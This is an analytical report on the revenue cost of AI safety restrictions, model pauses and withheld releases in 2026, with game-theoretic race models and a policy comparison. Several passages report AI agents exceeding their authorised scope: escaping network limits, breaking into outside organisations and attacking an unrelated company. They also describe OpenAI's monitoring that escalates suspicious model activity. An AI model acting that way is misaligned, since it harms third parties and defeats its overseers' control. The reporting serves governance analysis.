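Refusing a government customer has cost Anthropic little directly but may cost it more later. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic says government contracts provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government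 Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. On revenue of about $35 billion over the year to September, that is less than $350 million. This figure excludes contracts Anthropic might have won without the dispute.

Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that other customers might also delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company was still fighting it in court in the autumn. Companies that do business with the Pentagon therefore had reason to hesitate, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many did.

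### Whether caution also brings in customers

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. Safety work that makes models more reliable plausibly does appeal to businesses, but it doesn't follow that they will pay for restrictions that mainly protect other people.

The retention rule tested this fairly directly. Customers understood why Anthropic wanted the data, but many still would not use the models on those terms. When Anthropic let them keep the data themselves, banks, payment companies and software firms publicly endorsed the new system. These endorsements aren't independent evidence, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish and some came from firms that had helped with the design. They are plausible, though, since a bank wants to know if someone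 has stolen its employees' passwords.

Businesses therefore seem to value monitoring that protects them and leaves them in control, but it is less clear that they will pay extra for it. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and customers pay only their cloud provider for the storage. The system may still earn back its cost if it allows banks to buy Fable, but that revenue would come mainly from removing an obstacle that Anthropic had created.

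Anthropic's growth also shows that a company can impose restrictions and still sell a lot. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it was a year earlier. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900, according to Financial Express. On Vercel, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending in August, even though open models processed most of the text. Developers who could have used cheaper and less restricted models still paid for Claude, most likely because it did the work better.

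These figures don't show what Anthropic would have earned without its restrictions. If a company's revenue rises thirteenfold, outsiders would hardly notice if it had also lost a tenth of its potential sales. The figures are therefore better evidence that a company can afford restrictions than that restrictions cost no revenue.

A limited release can also work as advertising. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group in April, it told the world that the model was too capable to sell to everyone, and companies lobbied for access. Anthropic then had its fastest quarterly growth of the year, even though almost nobody could buy its best model for most of that quarter. Publicity shouldn't get much of the credit, since demand for coding agents was also rising quickly. But the quarter is evidence that withholding a model for a few months doesn't necessarily do visible damage.

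Publicity probably helps most when the restriction is short and the developer has something else to sell. People who read about Mythos Preview could buy Opus the same day and hope for a stronger model later. If Anthropic had kept every model of that class off the market for a year, the announcement might mainly have led customers to try a competitor.

### Whether computing power was the real limit

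A company that is short of chips might describe a limited release as cautious when it could not have served everyone anyway. It would then have given up less revenue than it appeared to, because it had no spare capacity to sell.

This is plausible for Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to charge about three times as much for it as it later charged for Mythos 5.2, which suggests the older model may have been expensive to run. A wide release could have taken computing power away from models that were already selling fast. But Anthropic chose its partners for their role in critical software and offered them some free use. If it had only wanted to ration scarce capacity, it could have raised the price and sold to the highest bidders.

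Safety or politics explains the restrictions on Mythos 5 and its successors much better than a shortage of chips does. Mythos and Fable share one underlying model, so they should need about the same computing power for the same task, and keeping a penetration tester on Fable saves little capacity. The 30-day retention rule saved no computing power, and the government ordered the June shutdown.

A shortage of computing capacity affects how much revenue a restriction costs, even when it isn't the reason for the restriction. If a developer has more customers than it can serve, blocking one request frees capacity for another, and the developer loses almost no revenue. The June shutdown may have cost Anthropic less for this reason, if it used the chips that had been running Fable to serve customers waiting for Opus.

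When a developer has spare capacity, the same block costs it nearly the full price of the request, because it has already paid for the chips. Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing power. If that capacity arrives faster than demand, each refused request and each excluded customer will cost the company more than in 2026.

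## Decisions to pause, withhold or release a model

Withholding a model puts more revenue at stake than restricting it with a classifier or an identity check, because a developer can still sell a restricted model but earns nothing from a withheld one for as long as the delay lasts. The largest developers have published rules about when they will withhold a model, and they have since loosened those rules.

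### What developers promised

Anthropic made the strictest promise. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the original commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If a new model had crossed a threshold six months before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to wait, even if rivals were already selling similar models without those safeguards.

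Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan told TIME the company did not feel that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

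The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

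In both situations, delay would lose Anthropic relatively few customers, because either no rival has a comparable model to sell or every rival faces similar burdens. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That gap has mattered more since November, when Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, because the policy links its definition of a highly capable model to that threshold. With OpenAI and Google both selling frontier models, Anthropic probably can't claim the lead that the first commitment requires.

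Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when it has not promised to pause, which leaves the decision then to its own judgement.

People who followed the change disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works on the policy, defends the change by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments as saying "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The commenter thought it would be odd to read an exception into that sentence for times when others were not delaying.

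GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

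Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's first commitment, by contrast, can lapse when a rival merely catches up.

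A developer can also change the thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of dramatically accelerated research. Under the new definition, Anthropic would not cross the threshold if other causes slowed progress by as much as AI sped it up. The change has a reasonable basis, since the threshold is meant to detect research that keeps getting faster. But it took effect one week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. The policy has no threshold for hacking. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company covers hacking in a separate framework written to meet legal requirements.

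### What they held back in 2026

The table lists the main decisions that developers made in 2026 without a government order.

| When | What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason | On sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class | Safeguards not ready | Claude Opus models |
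| July–August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Security of its research systems after the Hugging Face attack | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | OpenAI: parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, and its release | Launched on 3 September | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Summer | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the environments | Alignment and security | Released Claude models |
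| By mid-September | Meta: launch of a Muse model | Delayed launch | Safety and security concerns | Meta's earlier models |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | An agent that got past network limits | GPT-6 Astra |
| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.1 Sol |

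Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Developers use it heavily to build agents, so pausing it delays the products that earn the most.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is OpenAI's fullest account of its summer pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems first. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

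OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large training run had restarted by 1 September, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. It is harder to tell how much of the later pause, in September, was still in effect by November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, so it must have either trained that model before the pause or resumed some training since.

Anthropic described its pauses in a post on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

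The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its summer pause may slow its research more than the pause did. Like Anthropic's newer classifiers, it starts by checking the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

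With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of monitored work by about 17%. Even if the two-week summer pause had stopped all of OpenAI's research, it would have removed only about 4% of a year's work. Monitoring would remove more than that over a year if it covered at least a quarter of the company's research computing, and much of the loss would come after public attention had moved on.

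### How OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might be Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns.

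Later tests confirmed the worry. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file.

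On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it began selling the model. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release but does not forbid release. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give approved defenders access to some of those functions later.

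OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient, and it promised to provide the detailed evidence only on launch day, so outsiders had little chance to challenge the decision before the release. The UK AI Security Institute's simulation of unrequested attacks might have affected the decision, but the result came on 28 September, more than three weeks after sales began. The test left out some of OpenAI's safeguards, so it does not show that the release was a mistake.

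OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the changes to the attack and to Astra. The changes did not necessarily weaken the decision, since many of the new rules were stricter. But outsiders will find it harder to hold a developer to criteria that change during the decision.

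OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations, which annoyed subscribers who had expected access. Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy rollout" and said he was working to get Astra to everyone quickly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. His apology was for the order and speed of access, and OpenAI kept the cyber limits. But customers were pressing for a faster release of a model that OpenAI had rated Critical two days earlier.

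The delay probably cost OpenAI a modest amount of revenue. Our estimate assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra on 7 August, 27 days earlier, and that Astra would have raised revenue by 10% from its first day. OpenAI earned about $109 million a day in the third quarter, so on these assumptions the delay would have cost about $290 million, or 3% of the quarter's revenue. The 10% is a guess. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, and 7 August may be too early because it was still evaluating the model.

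### A stronger model withheld while a cheaper one went on sale

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, which it had planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

The result was surprising because GPT-6 Astra had never gone out of bounds in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had given it extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and set up tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether it would cheat. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and the model could stop, look for a safer way or try to get around the block, which it never did. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but within a month the company was withholding the next version because that version did not reliably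 respect its limits. Progress on this problem evidently does not carry over automatically from one model to the next.

OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could buy a new model, and those who needed the strongest public model could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lost only the extra money customers would have spent on the better model. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added $1 billion to revenue in its first quarter, and sales of Sol and the older Astra replaced 60% of that, withholding it would have cost $400 million.

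A developer with several models can therefore withhold the most dangerous one without losing much revenue. This is another form of separability, in which the developer gives up a dangerous model instead of the dangerous part of a single model. It works best when the cheaper model still on sale does most of what customers want and clearly has less of the dangerous ability. Demand for long autonomous work makes both conditions harder to meet, because customers pay a premium for an agent that can finish more of a job alone.

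### What Anthropic would do alone

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had just attacked a company unrelated to their task. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he worried a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

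Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
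2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that foreign companies do not race ahead while American ones slow down.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The second step may require the US government to waive antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. The third depends on foreign governments.

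The step that Anthropic took alone does not by itself slow progress. Evaluators might find a problem that delays a release, but Anthropic could also satisfy them and release its models on schedule. The steps that would directly slow progress all depended on other people. The Responsible Scaling Policy likewise separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

Evaluators could still make later promises more credible. If two developers agree to slow down, each needs to know that the other has, and an evaluator on site can check that far better than someone reading published reports. Altman followed Anthropic's example within a day and promised the same access, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported. He also said that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About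 The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse the full plan.

Mowshowitz thinks both companies have only partly kept this promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praised them for letting evaluators in but argued that evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Commercial secrecy also limited what METR could publish about Anthropic's research pace.

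Anthropic kept releasing models after the essay, including Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 in November. This is consistent with Amodei's statement that progress would still seem fast. But he also wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's two-week pause delayed the company's progress by at most two weeks, which is 2% to 4% of that time.

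Amodei returned to the subject in November and argued for legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He still considered a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.

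### Whether developers will give up revenue

The pauses of 2026 may show that developers will sacrifice revenue for safety. OpenAI dropped a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, which outsiders had not seen. OpenAI also discovered Astra's critical hacking ability on its own and announced its concern the next day. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and investors learned of the delay from the S-1. These cases are hard to explain as attempts to calm public anger about an incident.

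A more sceptical reading is that the pauses were short and left the main products on sale. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's pauses all followed incidents involving their models. The table includes no case in which a developer chose to stop selling a model that customers were already paying for. Fable 5 went off sale in June only because of a government order.

A short pause fits both readings, because a company that cared only about money might also have paused. Suppose a second public attack would have cut OpenAI's value by $50 billion. A delay that cost $290 million would then have paid for itself if it made such an attack 0.6 percentage points less likely. That is a small reduction for a company whose agents had recently broken into another firm, so the delay is little evidence that OpenAI considered harm to anyone else.

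Altman's statement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. A company preparing to sell shares has an extra reason to launch models quickly, because new capabilities can help justify its price to investors. Putting off the sale removes some of that pressure, though private investors also expect growth. But OpenAI may also have wanted better results to show investors, since its revenue had stalled in the autumn.

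Longer delays would better show whether a company is weighing only its own losses or also harm to outsiders. A company that considers only its own losses will release a model once the sales it would lose by waiting another week outweigh the trouble it would avoid. One that also considers harm to outsiders will wait longer. The strongest evidence of such concern would be a developer that withheld a finished model for many months while rivals sold similar ones and its own customers left.

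Developers could provide better evidence sooner by publishing what they expected a delayed model to earn, along with the tests it had to pass. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the company wrote down those tests before the delay and did not relax them as it lost more sales. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good first case. If OpenAI releases it, or a model built from it, the evaluators could report whether the released model stays within its limits on the tests that Astra failed in September.

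## How competitors and common rules change the cost of restraint

In the one-firm example, the expensive restriction cut expected harm by $16 billion a year and cost the firm $6 billion of profit. The example assumed that customers who lost the restricted uses went without them. Now suppose a rival supplies 75% of what the firm withholds, and each use is as risky as before. Expected harm then falls by only $4 billion a year, but the firm still loses $6 billion of profit.

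Society still gains, because customers get most of their benefits back from the rival and lose $2.25 billion instead of $9 billion. Society's net gain is $1.75 billion, compared with $7 billion without a rival. The firm's own reason for restraint may shrink too. Without a rival, restraint avoided an expected loss of $1.2 billion for the firm, because a catastrophe would have destroyed its value. If a catastrophe at the rival would also destroy the firm's value, for example because governments would then shut down the whole industry, restraint avoids an expected loss of only $0.3 billion.

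The restriction raises total risk if the rival's version is more than a third riskier per use, because three-quarters of the original use would continue at more than four-thirds of the original risk. At twice the risk per use, expected harm would rise by $8 billion. A rival with weaker safeguards could plausibly be that much riskier. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered nearly all of the dangerous questions in the BioTIER tests. But a rival's model may also be less capable, which would make each dangerous answer less useful.

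The firm may lose more than $6 billion, since customers who leave for one feature can move the rest of their business too. A rule that also binds the rival would prevent this extra loss and restore the full $16 billion cut in harm. But the rule would not make the firm want the restriction, which it refused even when it had no competitors.

### How long a head start lasts

Rivals that have nothing comparable to sell need time to replace what a developer withholds. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute has put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If the rival in the example needs four months to catch up and then supplies 75% of the withheld use, the restriction prevents $8 billion of expected harm in its first year, or $11 billion if the rival needs seven months.

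Other frontier developers can respond faster than open-weight ones, and some may already sell something similar, as Anthropic said of GPT-5.5 when the US government restricted Fable 5. A lag measures how long a rival takes to reach a given level of skill, which may differ from how long it takes for many people to start using its model. Running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware, so some attackers will be able to use one later than the lag suggests.

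A few months help defenders most when they can use the time to remove the weakness permanently. Project Glasswing and Anthropic's related work produced just over 9,300 software patches in about six months. At that pace, four months would allow about 6,200 patches and seven months about 10,900. Either total would be useful, though small compared with the number of flaws found.

The same four-month delay helps much less in biology. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to first authorisation, and a vaccine maker can't start until it knows which pathogen to target. Four months could still be long enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their checks on orders. With autonomous agents, the delay mainly helps the developer, which has more time to test a model before others sell something similar.

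### Why racing developers cut safety

A lag measures how quickly rivals catch up, but rivals also change their behaviour when a developer slows down. Economists and game theorists have modelled this response.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Bova, Müller and Harack restate and extend it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). In the model, each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could build a powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

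How hard the teams race depends on their "enmity", *e*. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 25% and accepts a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, the chance of disaster would be 50%.

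Adding teams increases the risk because it shrinks the leader's expected advantage. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about their positions in the race.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that every precaution slows developers down. Some safety work also improves the product, such as work that stops agents from deleting the wrong files. The model also assumes a single race with one prize, while AI developers earn money from a series of AI systems and can change course after each one.

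Bova and colleagues use the model to test a common rule that does not restrict speed. Before the race, every team pledges a share of any enormous profits to good causes, and the pledge takes effect only if all of them sign. This makes winning worth less compared with losing, so the teams behave as if their enmity were lower. If they pledge half the prize and value donated money 80% as much as money they keep, the leader's safety in the example above rises from 25% to 45%. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.41, because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the prize. Bova and colleagues find that the gains from joining are largest when the race is most dangerous, but acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

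### Whether governments could price developers into caution

Governments could also try to slow a race by making computing power more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Higher prices make them buy less for both purposes, so safety could improve or worsen.

Making computing power more expensive can increase or reduce safety, depending on how much safety (α) and performance (β) improve with extra computing power, and how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves (θ). If identical developers all face the same price, a higher price increases safety only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, so that α/β is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling the computing power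 used for both lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%, so a higher price helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by about 19%, so a tax on chips would reduce safety. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier AI.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can raise the risk, even if the favoured developer is somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals may cut safety to keep up. This is reason to doubt that a slightly more cautious company always makes the world safer by gaining ground. The result about large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning stays the same however capable the winning system is, which fits AI sales poorly. The researchers checked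 their claims by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them in general.

### When profit alone can slow a race

Developers might slow down without any rule if they fear a disaster enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. If either firm goes above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

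A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's. The safe level rises at *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The result depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either one earns more by racing whatever the other does.
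- Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep to the safe pace. Both would earn more at the safe pace, but a firm that slows down alone may simply lose its lead.
- Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

A common rule would help most when the danger is in the middle range, where each firm wants to slow down as long as the other does. When the danger is lower, the firms would have a reason to break the rule, so it would need penalties. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is "low" by this measure could still be far too high for everyone else.

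Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can hide its most advanced model until release, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In a version of the middle case with a limit on the danger, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay before a rival responds is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could make restraint easier to sustain. This supports the case for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

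The firms in the model know where the safe level is, and they face no danger below it. Real developers know neither the safe level nor the chance of disaster above it, so two companies that both wanted to stay safe could disagree about whether they had already exceeded it.

### What one developer can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between restraint by one developer and a rule that applies to all of them. In the paper's scenario, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

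| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level | Varies by lab | 57% |
| Common rule that can delay the end by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, cutting the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. Even so, the lab achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

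Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept it if it cuts the total danger by 0.25%, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3%. It counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75%, and the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival adds the other 7.5 points.

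These figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, which partly explains why competition plays such a large role. When Gan lowered the assumed risk at full speed to 25%, a common rule reduced it to about 4%. Competition then accounted for 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, down from 65% in the main case.

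A bigger limitation for the argument about revenue is that the model's labs earn nothing from customers and compete only for a final prize, so the model can't measure what they would lose by restricting a product today. The common rule is also extreme, since it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for, but it still leaves a 47% risk.

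Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. This seems to contradict the worry about open-weight models, but it requires complete and instant publication. A developer that releases an open-weight model months after training it, and keeps its methods secret, still has a lead to protect. Gan also leaves out that full publication would give the findings to foreign rivals.

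### An experiment with people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round onwards, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

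A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. They made the unsafe choice 58% of the time. The share was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

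The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weak. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe option. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen safely and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing unsafely next were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafely.

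Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. Unsafe players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. A company with a board and safety staff may also behave differently from a stranger playing for £2. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that people match a rival's carelessness, which would make early restraint by the whole industry more valuable than the same restraint later.

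### Which rules would bind rivals

A common rule lowers the cost of restraint only if it covers the rivals that customers would switch to and those rivals can't easily ignore it. To reduce the risk from research automation, the rule also has to apply to models that developers use internally.

| Measure | Rivals covered | Enforcement | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six US companies that signed | Voluntary, with no penalties | Includes monitoring of models, but no limit on research speed |
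| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None | None | None yet |
| Illinois's audits | Developers within the state's legal reach | By the state | Only where auditors can examine unreleased models |
| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Fines, and powers to restrict or withdraw a model | Limited |
| China's draft export controls | Developers in China | None while they remain a draft | Little, since export controls govern what leaves the country |
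| Compulsory insurance (a proposal) | Every developer that must hold cover | Government penalties, and insurers' power to refuse cover | Yes, if policies cover accidents before release |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that a lab gains as much from speeding up after signing as it did before. Even if the accord led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in his model would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would bring the risk down to 4%.

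In the letter, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter binds nobody, but it could make a later rule easier to enforce, for example by leading to ways of measuring a rival's research speed.

Audits such as those in Illinois make it harder to break a rule unnoticed. They equalise the cost of restraint only if every developer has to meet the same standard. If auditors check each company against its own policy, the company with the loosest policy gives up the least by complying.

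The EU can impose a stronger penalty, fining the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. Using the previous year's revenue limits the fine for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. It earned roughly $4.6 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $140 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. A fine based on 2026 revenue could exceed $1.5 billion, but that is far below the $6 billion the firm in the example would save by refusing the expensive restriction. The EU's power to take a model off the European market matters more, though it would be harder to use against a foreign developer that has already put its model's files online.

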